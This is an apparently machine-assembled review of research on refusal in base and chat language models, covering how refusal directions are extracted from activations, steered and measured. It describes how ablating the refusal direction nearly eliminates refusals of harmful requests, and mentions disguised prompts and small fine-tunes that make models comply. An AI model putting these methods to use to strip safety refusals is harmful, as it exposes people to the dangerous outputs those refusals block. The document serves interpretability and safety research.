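# Refusal in base language models: what it shows about where refusal comes from

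## Base models, chat models and how refusal is measured

A refusal is a reply in which a language model declines to do what the user asked. Developers train chat assistants to refuse requests for things like phishing emails or weapons instructions. They start with a base model, which only continues text, and fine-tune it into a chat model, which answers most requests and declines some. Refusal is usually attributed to the fine-tuning, but two findings from 2024 complicate that explanation. Some base models decline harmful requests when researchers write the requests as dialogue, and a direction in a chat model's internal activations that controls refusal also has effects in the base model it was built from. Whether this means that refusal predates fine-tuning, and in what sense, depends on what text went into training and on how researchers count refusals.

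### From predicting text to answering requests

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. Software splits each document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the document. Nothing in this objective concerns users, requests or harm, but a model that trains on enough transcripts of people declining requests will get better at predicting refusals.

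Many developers then add mid-training, a late stage that keeps the next-token objective but uses a smaller, selected mix of data, often including written instructions and answers. Post-training follows: supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, training on people's or models' preferences between replies, and reinforcement learning. Developers deliberately teach refusal at this stage, and they don't always need much data to do it. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned three base models on 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. They then tested the models on 420 prompts from StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests in plain and disguised forms. Before fine-tuning, Google's Gemma-2-9B gave harmful answers to 72.1 percent of these prompts. That share fell to 31.0 percent after supervised fine-tuning and to zero after ORPO, a preference method.

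A "base model" is a model released without any chat or safety fine-tuning. The label carries no guarantee about the training data, which varies from model to model and which developers often do not disclose. Post-training turns a base model into a chat model, which some papers call an instruct model.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) points out that a base model given only a question is likely to continue with another question rather than an answer, since questions on web pages often come in lists. That continuation is neither a refusal nor compliance. To get a response that could count as either, the experimenter has to supply a text that an assistant's reply would plausibly continue.

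Chat models use a fixed format, the chat template, which wraps the user's instruction in special markers and ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Researchers often take measurements at the template tokens after the instruction, called post-instruction tokens, because by then the model has processed the whole request but has not begun to reply. For base models, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, used plainer templates, such as "USER" before the instruction and "ASSISTANT" after it.

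A base model's refusal rate depends on both the model and the prompt, and the prompt can change it greatly. In the comments on *Base LLMs refuse too*, one of its authors described a check on Pythia 12B, an open model pretrained on a public text collection called the Pile. The model refused 13 percent of harmful requests when the prompt added only speaker labels, and all of them when it also opened with a sentence about a helpful and polite assistant. Many of the replies in the second case were "incompetent refusals", which claim not to understand or be able to help, without objecting to the request. The effect of the prompt helps explain a contradiction in the literature. Arditi and colleagues wrote that base models do not refuse harmful requests, which fits a bare question, while Kissane and colleagues reported later the same year that they do, which fits a scripted dialogue.

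### A direction in the residual stream

The second finding concerns the inside of the network. All these models are transformers, which keep a running vector of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds to it the outputs of attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. We write $h_i^{(l)}(p)$ for the vector's value at position $i$ and layer $l$ when the model processes prompt $p$.

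To find a direction connected with refusal, Arditi and colleagues ran each chat model on 128 harmful instructions from published test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They averaged the activations over each set and subtracted:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h_i^{(l)}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h_i^{(l)}(p)$$

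The difference in means yields one candidate vector for each combination of layer and post-instruction position, and most candidates are useless. The difference picks up whatever separates the two sets of prompts, which could be topic or phrasing as easily as harm.

The researchers used held-out prompts to select the candidate whose removal most reduced refusal of harmful instructions. They considered only candidates that also produced refusals when added on harmless instructions and whose removal barely changed the model's output on those instructions. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a vector might work simply by blocking the word "I" that opens so many refusals. For Llama-3 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, the selected direction came from layer 12 of 32. The refusal direction is therefore, by construction, a direction that controls refusal in the chat model, and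 its effect in a base model played no part in the selection.

Two interventions use the vector. Addition pushes activations towards the harmful mean:

$$h' = h + r$$

Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction. With $\hat r = r/\lVert r\rVert$, the vector scaled to length one,

$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r$$

Real residual streams have thousands of dimensions, but a two-dimensional example shows how ablation and addition work. Suppose the mean activation is (5, 5) on harmful prompts and (2, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful mean has a component of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 along the unit vector, so ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The harmless mean has a component of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so ablation subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and also leaves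 (0.8, −0.6). The two means are now identical, so a later layer that used this direction to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts can no longer do so. Adding r to the harmless mean gives (2, 1) + (3, 4) = (5, 5), which is the harmful mean.

Subtracting r can also suppress refusal, but it shifts harmless prompts more than ablation does. In the example, subtraction moves the harmless mean by 5 units, to (−1, −3), where no ordinary prompt lies, while ablation moves it by 2. Arditi and colleagues saw the same pattern in practice. On ordinary web text, Llama-3 8B Instruct had a prediction loss of 2.348 unmodified, 2.362 under ablation and 2.469 under subtraction. They added the vector only at the layer it came from, but ablated its direction at every layer and position so that no later component could reintroduce it.

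### One direction, with qualifications

The main result was that a single direction mediates refusal in all 13 chat models tested, which came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from the test set JailbreakBench. Ablating the direction cut Llama-3 8B Instruct's refusal rate from 95 percent to 1 percent. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga was potentially harmful. Ablation hardly changed general ability, apart from a consistent drop on TruthfulQA, whose questions about misconceptions and conspiracy theories are close to the kind that chat models refuse.

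Arditi and colleagues called this an existence proof. They wrote that "refusal direction" was a functional name and that the vector might equally represent "harm" or "danger". Most later work has questioned what the direction represents or whether refusal depends on a single direction.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of taking a difference in means, with a penalty for changing harmless outputs. They found cones of directions, which are regions of activation space where every vector controls refusal. They also found directions that are independent in the strict sense that intervening on one does not affect the other. The optimised directions did 40 percent less damage to TruthfulQA scores on average than the difference in means, which suggests that the difference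 in means also captures something unrelated to refusal.

The direction also depends on which refusals go into the average. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance in three chat models. Some kinds concerned harm, and others concerned requests that were too incomplete to answer or beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Yet on Gemma-2-9B-it, adding any of the 11 directions at full strength raised the refusal rate above 90 percent for both harmful and harmless prompts. The style of refusal varied with the direction. The direction from incomplete requests produced terse expressions of confusion, while those from safety prompts produced refusals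 that talked about illegality and harm.

Ablation gave less uniform results. With the safety direction removed, safety refusals fell sharply, but the models still refused about 30 to 50 percent of the prompts in the categories unrelated to safety. Ablating a direction averaged over all 11 categories removed between 69.5 and 87.1 percent of refusals, depending on the model, which was more than ablating any single-category direction did. The paper makes no claim about base models, but if "I don't understand" and "that would be illegal" rely on partly separate mechanisms in a chat model, it would be rash to assume that a base model's incompetent refusals depend on the safety direction.

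Refusal vectors with low cosine similarity can also act through largely the same mechanism. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) obtained refusal vectors for two small chat models by three methods and traced which connections in the network carried each vector's effect. The vectors had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another, but their circuits overlapped by roughly 90 percent or more, and a circuit found with one vector worked for the others. Cosine similarity alone is therefore weak evidence about whether two models, or two training stages, share a mechanism.

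The most important qualification is that recognising harm is distinct from refusing. Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose work *Minionese* (2026) summarises, extracted a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens after it, and showed by intervention that the two are separable. When a disguised prompt gets past a model's refusal, the model can still represent the request as harmful. In a chat model that refuses nearly every harmful prompt, subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average mixes the two directions. Some researchers therefore sort prompts by whether the model refused them. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) averages over refused and non-refused prompts, but otherwise keeps the single-direction method and the same two interventions. Recognition and refusal could plausibly diverge much further in a base model, which may represent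 a request as harmful without refusing it.

### Counting refusals

All of these results depend on a rule for classifying replies as refusals. The simplest rule is a list of phrases. Arditi and colleagues used twelve, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot", and counted a reply as a refusal if any of them appeared anywhere in it. For quick checks during the search for a refusal direction, they didn't generate replies. Instead, they added up the probabilities of the few tokens that each model tends to start refusals with. For Llama-3, the only such token was "I". This shortcut works because post-training has given chat models standard ways to open a refusal. Base models have no such standard openings, so a reply that starts with "I" may or may not be a refusal.

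Phrase lists err in both directions. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a medical answer that says sorry about the patient's discomfort and then helps. A filter that looks for "sorry" counts this answer as a refusal. Arditi and colleagues show a Qwen model that recites a refusal and then supplies a harmful outline. They also show replies with no refusal phrase and no harmful content, such as one that answers a demand for proof of a flat Earth by explaining that the Earth is round. They therefore added a second score from Llama Guard 2, a model that labels content as safe or unsafe.

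A safety label, however, records whether a response is harmful, not whether the model refused. A base model that responds to a harmful request with gibberish or a string of further questions has produced safe content without refusing. Gemma-2-9B's 72.1 percent on StrongREJECT therefore does not mean that the base model refused the other 27.9 percent, particularly as some of those prompts were in code.

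The alternative is to ask another language model whether the reply is a refusal. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that such a judge did better than keyword matching. It collected two verdicts per reply and counted a refusal if either verdict was positive, which biases the count upwards. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) notes that a judge with safety training may refuse to assess a reply, so that study used a phrase list followed by human review. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) recommends testing any judge against human annotators, and warns that purpose-built refusal classifiers, which are trained on generic data, can miss the refusals of a particular application. The untidy output of a base model presumably differs even more from that training data.

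Direct comparisons of scoring methods on base models are scarce. Nguyen and colleagues ran one on Gemma-2-9B with 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. On the model after supervised fine-tuning, phrase matching counted 36.0 percent of responses as refusals and Llama Guard 3 counted none. On the base model, phrase matching counted 0.4 percent (one prompt) and Llama Guard 3.2 percent (eight prompts). They conclude that phrase lists miss base-model refusals because base models do not reliably use the stock wording. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The counts are small, and Nguyen and colleagues themselves note that Llama Guard classifies content by whether it is harmful and would label a polite refusal safe. The eight responses it flagged may well be unsafe continuations rather than refusals.

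Many of these experiments use 100 prompts, so a refusal rate near one half has a standard error of five percentage points. A difference between 3 percent and 90 percent would show up under any scoring rule, but for a base model somewhere in the middle, the choice of phrase list or judge could change the result by more than the effect being studied.

### Three accounts of origin

It is still unsettled how much of refusal comes from pretraining and how much from fine-tuning. On the amplification account, pretraining builds a working refusal mechanism and fine-tuning strengthens it. On the connection account, the model learns to recognize harm in pretraining, and fine-tuning connects that recognition to refusing. On the data account, base models refuse because their training data included assistant-style or safety-filtered text. The data account is compatible with either of the others, since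 it concerns the text a mechanism came from, while they concern how much of the mechanism is in place before fine-tuning.

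## The chat model's refusal direction measured in base models

Arditi and colleagues worked almost entirely with chat models, but in Appendix J of their paper they examine whether fine-tuning creates the refusal direction from scratch or only connects refusals to a direction that already exists in the base model. They took the direction from each chat model and looked for it in the activations of the corresponding base model.

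### The comparison in Appendix J

They did this for four pairs of models. They ran the base and chat models in each pair on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, with a newline added to the end of each instruction. They recorded the residual stream at every layer and used only the activations at the newline. The chat model also received the part of its template that comes before the instruction, but not the part that comes after. The base model received only the instruction and the newline.

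At each layer they computed the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction:

$$\cos(h, r) = \frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}$$

The vector $r$ is always the chat model's selected direction, taken from a single layer, while $h$ changes with the prompt, the layer and the model. The gap between harmful and harmless prompts is the informative quantity. The absolute value means little, because $h$ also contains everything the two sets of prompts have in common.

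In all four pairs, similarity was high on harmful prompts and low on harmless ones, and the base model's curves resembled the chat model's. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the base model already has this representation and that safety fine-tuning repurposes it for refusal.

The meaning of the curves depends on their premise that base models do not refuse, which Kissane and colleagues later contradicted. If a base model never refuses, its activations along the direction can't reflect a decision to refuse, and the result favours the connection account. If it does refuse when the prompt is a dialogue, the same curves could come from a working refusal mechanism, as the amplification account predicts. Appendix J reports no replies from the base models, so it doesn't show which reading is correct.

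Some resemblance between the two models was likely whatever the direction represents, because a chat model starts from its base model's weights. Arditi and colleagues also cite several studies in which fine-tuning left the relevant internal circuitry largely unchanged. A direction that separates two sets of prompts in the chat model will therefore probably separate them in the base model too, whether the sets differ in harm, topic or phrasing. The comparison has no control for this, such as a direction computed from two sets of prompts that differ only in topic.

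### Two differences between the prompt sets

One of the harmful instructions asks for a guide to cheating in online exams, and one of the harmless ones asks for two benefits of going to college. A chat model refuses the first and answers the second, so the two sets differ both in harmfulness and in whether the model refuses. Arditi and colleagues made these differences coincide more closely in their validation and test sets by dropping harmful instructions that a model seemed unlikely to refuse and harmless ones that it seemed likely to refuse. This filtering makes sense for finding a vector that controls refusal, but it leaves out harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. Those cases would show whether the vector tracks harmfulness or refusal.

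A small example shows how this could produce the result in Appendix J. Suppose a model represents harm along one axis and refusal along a second, perpendicular axis. In the chat model, the mean for harmful prompts is 3 units higher than the mean for harmless ones on the harm axis and 4 units higher on the refusal axis. The refusal direction is then (3, 4), with unit vector (0.6, 0.8), and the two means lie 5 units apart along it. Now suppose a base model represents harm just as strongly but doesn't represent refusal. Its means differ by (3, 0), so the chat model's refusal direction still separates them by 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 units, entirely because of the difference in harm.

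In this example the gap is much larger in the chat model than in the base model, whereas Arditi and colleagues found similar curves. This mismatch would count against the explanation if the chat model's activations at the newline already contained the refusal component. If it appears only at the template tokens after the instruction, the chat model's means at the newline also differ by (3, 0), and both models show a gap of 1.8.

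### Separating harmfulness from refusal

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that the two signals appear at different tokens. It compares activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the template in three chat models (Llama-2 7B Chat, Llama-3 8B Instruct and Qwen2 7B Instruct). The model has processed the whole instruction by both positions, and the only difference is that by the second it has also processed the post-instruction tokens.

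Removing the post-instruction tokens lowered the refusal rate on harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard test set, from 100 to 85.3 percent for Llama-2, from 96 to 58.9 percent for Llama-3 and from 98 to 81.3 percent for Qwen2. The models still refused most of the instructions, so the template strengthens refusal but isn't necessary for it.

Zhao and colleagues then used the kinds of prompt that Arditi and colleagues had left out. For harmless requests that the models refused, they drew on XSTest, a set of innocent questions with alarming words in them. Llama-3, for instance, refused to explain how to "strangle options" for profit. They also collected harmful requests that the models answered. At each layer and position they computed the mean activation $\mu$ for refused harmful prompts and for accepted harmless ones, and scored each of the unusual prompts by which mean it was closer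 to:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model answered mostly scored positive, and harmless requests that it refused mostly scored negative, so the activations grouped by harmfulness. At the last template token the pattern was reversed and the activations grouped by whether the model refused, although in Llama-2 this happened only in the later layers. The researchers also tested neighbouring tokens, but only the last instruction token grouped these two kinds of request by harmfulness in all three models.

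The harmfulness direction is the difference between the harmful and harmless means at the last instruction token, and the refusal direction is the difference between the refused and accepted means at the last template token. On Llama-2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. For comparison, the activations' similarity with the refusal direction averaged 0.57 for new prompts that Llama-2 refused and −0.14 for those it accepted.

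Adding either direction to harmless instructions can make a model refuse them. On Llama-3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in 94 percent of cases at its best layer, and the refusal direction in 100 percent. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on the other two models. An experiment that only counts refusals therefore can't show that the two directions do different things.

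Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a "reply inversion task". After the instruction, they asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. For a harmless instruction the right answer is "No", which is also a refusal-like word. A vector should change that answer to "Certainly" if it makes the model treat the instruction as harmful, but leave it as "No" if it only makes the model more inclined to decline.

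On Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction changed answers about harmless instructions from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Results on Llama-3 were consistent with these.

The two interventions aren't quite equivalent because the researchers applied the vectors to different tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the extra question, but added the refusal direction to every input token, including the template, because it had almost no effect when restricted to the instruction. Some of the contrast could therefore come from where they added the vectors. They also had to word the question differently for different models, which sometimes responded to the original instruction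 instead. I would still treat the result as evidence, since the experiment on unusual prompts supported the same conclusion without any steering.

The harmfulness direction also varies more by kind of harm than the refusal direction does. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other kinds of harm, while the average for the corresponding refusal directions was 0.89. The same comparison in a base model would show whether its signal varies by kind of harm, like the harmfulness direction in these chat models, or is nearly uniform, like the refusal direction.

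Zhao and colleagues tested no base models, but their results affect how the measurements in Appendix J can be interpreted. In nine of the 13 chat models, Arditi and colleagues selected a direction from the last template token, where refusal dominates. Arditi and colleagues then looked for that direction at a newline directly after the instruction, close to where harmfulness dominates. The similar curves may therefore show that the base and chat models both represent harm by the end of a harmful instruction, and show little about the later step at which the chat model turns this into a refusal. This is an inference, since Zhao and colleagues did not test an added newline. Their chat models also refused most harmful instructions without the template tokens, so part of the refusal signal may already be present at the end of the instruction.

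### How the overlap changes with depth

A refusal direction also captures harmfulness, more at some layers than at others. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted a refusal direction and a harmfulness direction at every layer of several chat models. They used the same two token positions as Zhao and colleagues, with 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts for their two main models. In Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, the cosine similarity between the two directions peaked around layer 12 and fell through layers 20 to 28, with the directions nearly perpendicular by layer 27.

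Arditi and colleagues selected a refusal direction for Llama-3 8B Instruct from layer 12, at the first token after the instruction, which marks the end of the user's turn. If that slightly older model has the same profile, this is the depth at which harmfulness and refusal are hardest to tell apart. Both the layer and the token position make it more likely that the direction contains a large harmfulness component, which a base model could share without having any tendency to refuse.

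In Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct, the similarity stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 across most of the network, with no comparable peak in the middle layers. In a pair of models with similarities this low, harm recognition alone would explain less of a gap along the refusal direction. Chua and colleagues found the cleanest separation in Llama and Gemma and more mixing in Mistral and Qwen, which is hard to reconcile with the low similarities they report for Qwen elsewhere.

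### What the correlation leaves open

Appendix J compares activations with a direction, which is a weaker test than comparing two directions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) makes the stronger comparison on OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It computes the chat model's refusal direction from requests the model refuses and requests it answers, and a second direction in the base model from harmful and harmless prompts. At layer 16, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.155, which the paper calls a weak precursor.

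A cosine of 0.155 means that the gap between the base model's two means, measured along the chat model's direction, is only 15.5 percent of the full distance between them. Most of what separates harmful from harmless prompts in the base model lies in other directions. The cosine is still well above that of two random directions, which is typically around 0.016 in magnitude in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a common size for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. This comparison somewhat overstates how unusual the overlap is, because real activations vary far more along some directions than others.

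The two results are compatible. Harmful prompts can score higher than harmless ones along the chat model's direction even if that direction accounts for only a small part of the difference between them. The studies also used different models, prompts and token positions, any of which could affect the size of the overlap. But the OLMo-3 result makes it harder to say that the base model already has the refusal direction. It fits better with the view that the base model represents harm and post-training builds most of the refusal direction. This interpretation is tentative, since Cheng and colleagues found that refusal vectors with low cosine similarity can act through largely the same circuit.

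Neither comparison shows that the base model uses the direction, because activations can differ along a direction that no later layer uses. Testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention. Kissane and colleagues, for example, steered the base model with the chat model's vector. A representation can also persist while behaviour changes. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful instructions, the models began to comply with new harmful instructions, but their harmfulness scores at the last instruction token hardly changed.

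The correlation also doesn't show whether the data account is correct. Appendix J does not cover what the four base models were trained on, so their representation could come from ordinary text about crime and danger, from transcripts of assistants refusing requests, or from both. Separating recognition of harm from refusal inside a base model would require harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it declines, the kinds of prompt that Zhao and colleagues used. Researchers would have to write these prompts as dialogue to get either answers or refusals.

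## Base models that refuse, and steering them with chat-model directions

Appendix J left two questions open: whether base models refuse when the prompt sets up an assistant's reply, and whether the chat model's direction affects what they write. Kissane and colleagues tested both in September 2024 on three base models. They compared Google's Gemma 2 9B and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B with the developers' own chat versions, and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B with Vicuna 7B, a chat model trained from LLaMA 1's weights.

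### Giving a base model an assistant's turn

The researchers gave each model 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench and counted a reply as a refusal if it started with a stock phrase like those Arditi and colleagues used. They expected this rule to miss some refusals, so they also checked replies by hand.

The researchers had to adjust the prompt templates for some of the base models. Qwen's base model worked with the chat version's template, so they left it unchanged. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given the chat template, so they renamed the speaker who replies from "model" to "assistant" and added a colon after each speaker's name. For LLaMA 1, they kept Vicuna's speaker labels but dropped its opening description of a helpful and polite assistant, because they didn't want the base model to pick up the behaviour from the prompt.

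The label "assistant" may encourage refusal, since a base model predicts what a speaker of that kind would write. In the comments on *Base LLMs refuse too*, one reader noted that assistants commonly refuse harmful instructions. Another guessed that a base model would predict much less scrupulous behavior from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". That guess is plausible but untested, and the post's refusal rates apply only to a speaker labeled "assistant".

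All the replies came from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. This produces one fixed reply per prompt and doesn't show how likely other replies were. Suppose that "I" has a probability of 0.3 as the first token and leads to a refusal, while "Here", "First" and "To" have 0.2 each and lead to compliance. Greedy decoding picks "I" and the model refuses, although random sampling would produce compliance at least 60 percent of the time. Greedy decoding can also produce compliance when refusal is more likely overall but split between several openings. A greedy refusal rate of 48 percent therefore doesn't mean that the average probability of refusal is 48 percent.

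### How often the base models refused

On average, the three base models refused 48 percent of the harmful requests, and the chat models refused 90 percent. Both groups refused 3 percent of the harmless ones. LLaMA 1 7B refused about half of the harmful requests, so the other two base models, Gemma and Qwen, must also have averaged about half. Many of their refusals read like a chat model's.

Because the base models refused few harmless requests, the template can't simply be making them decline everything. The chat models refused 42 percentage points more of the harmful requests and no more of the harmless ones, so on this test fine-tuning widened a distinction that the base models already made.

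Kissane and colleagues later added a note that Qi and colleagues (2024) had already recorded refusals by two other base models, Llama-2 7B and Gemma-1 7B. Kissane's group regards its main contributions as the steering experiments and a comparison of models trained before and after ChatGPT.

### Adding and removing the direction

The steering experiments apply a vector from the chat model to the base model's activations. This is possible because the chat model has the same architecture and starts from the base model's weights.

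Kissane and colleagues extracted one direction from the chat model and another from the base model, and tested both in the base model. They computed each direction as the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions, using 32 pairs. This is a quarter of the number Arditi and colleagues used, so each mean has roughly twice the sampling error. They added and ablated the directions at the same layers and token positions as Arditi and colleagues, but multiplied the added vector by a tunable coefficient instead of using its natural length. The coefficient, which ablation lacks, makes addition an easier test to pass, because a large value can push activations far beyond what ordinary prompts produce.

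With the direction added, the base models refused over 88 percent of the harmful requests, close to the chat models' 90 percent. Adding it also made them refuse harmless requests from Alpaca. The base-model and chat-model vectors almost always produced slightly different replies.

Adding this direction shows that the base model's later layers can turn it into a refusal, but not that the model relies on it when refusing without steering. Ablating the direction tests for that reliance. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, ablation removed nearly all refusals of harmful requests, whether the direction came from the base model or the chat model.

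Ablation could also lower the refusal count by garbling the model's output, since a garbled reply doesn't start with "I cannot". The researchers read the replies partly for this reason, and they show an example in which Gemma's base model complies after ablation. They don't report a comparison with ablating a random direction, which would show how much of the drop comes from removing this particular direction. Arditi and colleagues found that ablation did little damage to chat models' general ability, which makes disruption less likely here, but they did not check base models.

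Kissane and colleagues take these results as support for the amplification account. They infer that chat fine-tuning did not create the ability to refuse from scratch, because the base models already refused. In Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, the chat model's refusal direction also induced refusals in the base model, and ablating it stopped them. They conclude that these base models already use the same representations and mechanisms as the chat models, and that "chat fine-tuning is reinforcing the existing circuits". They see refusal as one example of how pretraining produces "surprisingly rich capabilities that can be amplified during fine-tuning".

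For these two models, the results count against a strict version of the connection account, in which the base model recognises harm but has no link from that recognition to refusing. Such a model would not refuse half of the harmful requests, and pushing its activations towards the harmful mean would not produce refusals. The results are compatible with a weaker version, in which the link exists in the base model and fine-tuning makes it much more reliable, but that version is hard to distinguish from amplification. The results do not count against the data account, because both models may have learned to refuse from assistant-style text in pretraining.

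Ablation has had little effect on refusals in some base models. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) added and ablated a refusal direction in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, using a direction taken from the base model itself. Addition raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 1 to 59 percent, but ablation lowered the rate on harmful requests only from 21 to 17 percent. In the earlier experiments, addition also worked on LLaMA 1 7B, while ablation had little effect. Most of the refusals these two models produce without steering therefore seem to depend on something other than the ablated direction.

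Du and colleagues don't report testing the chat model's direction in Llama-3.1-8B's base model, so their result doesn't directly contradict the one for Gemma and Qwen. The strongest evidence for a shared, working mechanism therefore comes from two base models, one of which has only half a billion parameters.

### Refusal rates in later studies

Three later papers measured refusal in other base models, each as a starting point for a different investigation. Du and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 100 requests from AdvBench. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured refusal in three models, using harmful requests from BeaverTails and HarmBench, before searching the models for the neurons responsible. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (Peng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested the base and chat versions of three models on 200 requests from GuidedBench.

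*SafeEvo* lists its third pretraining-only model as Mistral-7B-v0.1, but the model it tested was almost certainly Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. The paper's description of the experiments names the Instruct model and explains that the base model did not follow the instruction format reliably. The appendix also names the Instruct model in its record of the neuron search and in its HarmBench results. The table below therefore puts this model's refusal rates in the chat column.

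| Model | Study | Harmful requests | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and LLaMA 1 7B, average | Kissane and colleagues | JailbreakBench (100) | 48% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Du and colleagues | AdvBench (100) | 21% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Peng and colleagues | GuidedBench (200) | 47.5% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Yu and colleagues | BeaverTails | 48.04% | not given |
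| Llama-3-8B | Yu and colleagues | HarmBench (159) | 55.35% | not given |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Yu and colleagues | BeaverTails | 35.15% | not given |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Yu and colleagues | HarmBench (159) | 61.01% | not given |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Peng and colleagues | GuidedBench (200) | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Peng and colleagues | GuidedBench (200) | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, listed as Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Yu and colleagues | BeaverTails | not given | 15.63% |
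| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, listed as Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Yu and colleagues | HarmBench (159) | not given | 35.85% |

Refusal rates for individual base models range from 21 to 97.5 percent, so post-training has much more room to increase refusal in some models than in others. It added 77 percentage points to Llama-3.1-8B's rate in the study by Du and colleagues, and 2.5 points to Qwen3.5-9B's rate on GuidedBench. Peng and colleagues suggest that high refusal rates before post-training could come from safety filtering or safety examples in the pretraining data. The instruction-tuned Mistral model refused fewer harmful requests than either base model in the same study, so fine-tuning a model to follow instructions doesn't guarantee a high refusal rate.

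Some base models rarely refuse. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) describes Falcon3-7B-Base as a model that does not refuse, although much of its output for harmful requests was degenerate text.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

Llama-3.1-8B appears twice in the table, at 21 and 47.5 percent. The studies used 100 and 200 prompts, so the standard error of the difference is about 5.4 points. The 26.5-point gap is nearly five times that, which makes it very unlikely to be sampling noise. The two studies used different requests and may also have used different templates and scoring rules. Du and colleagues labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant" and looked for stock phrases at the start of the reply. Peng and colleagues do not describe a template or scoring rule in the appendix where they report their rates, so the cause of the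 gap is unclear.

The ranking of two models can change even within a single study. Yu and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B refused more often than Qwen-2.5-7B on BeaverTails (48.04 to 35.15 percent) but less often on HarmBench (55.35 to 61.01 percent). The two tests differed in both their requests and their scoring. Yu and colleagues counted stock phrases and direct statements declining the request for BeaverTails, but applied a refusal classifier to the first 150 characters of each reply for HarmBench.

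The BeaverTails figures are also inconsistent. According to the appendix, the test used 50 prompts and the Mistral model refused eight of them, or 16 percent, but the main table gives 15.63 percent. A single run on 50 prompts can only produce multiples of 2 percent, and none of the three published figures is one. The discrepancy is small for Mistral, but reporting two decimal places is misleading. If the sample was 50 prompts, a rate near one half would have a standard error of about seven percentage points.

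Whether a base model refuses also depends on the topic of the request. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested models on sensitive questions about culture and found that base models almost never refused them, while most models with alignment training refused them more often than less sensitive questions. A base model that refuses half of the requests for help with crimes may therefore answer nearly everything in other areas where a chat model is cautious. Its overall refusal rate depends on how much of the test set is about crimes.

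Base models are also unusually sensitive to the text around a request, as Pythia 12B was to an opening sentence about a polite assistant. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found that the opening tokens of a reply strongly affect whether the base model Olmo-3-7B refuses both harmless and harmful requests. Because of this sensitivity, Kissane and colleagues warned against reading much into their exact rates. Using the same template for every model doesn't solve the problem, because a format that suits one base model can make another produce nonsense, as Gemma's chat template did.

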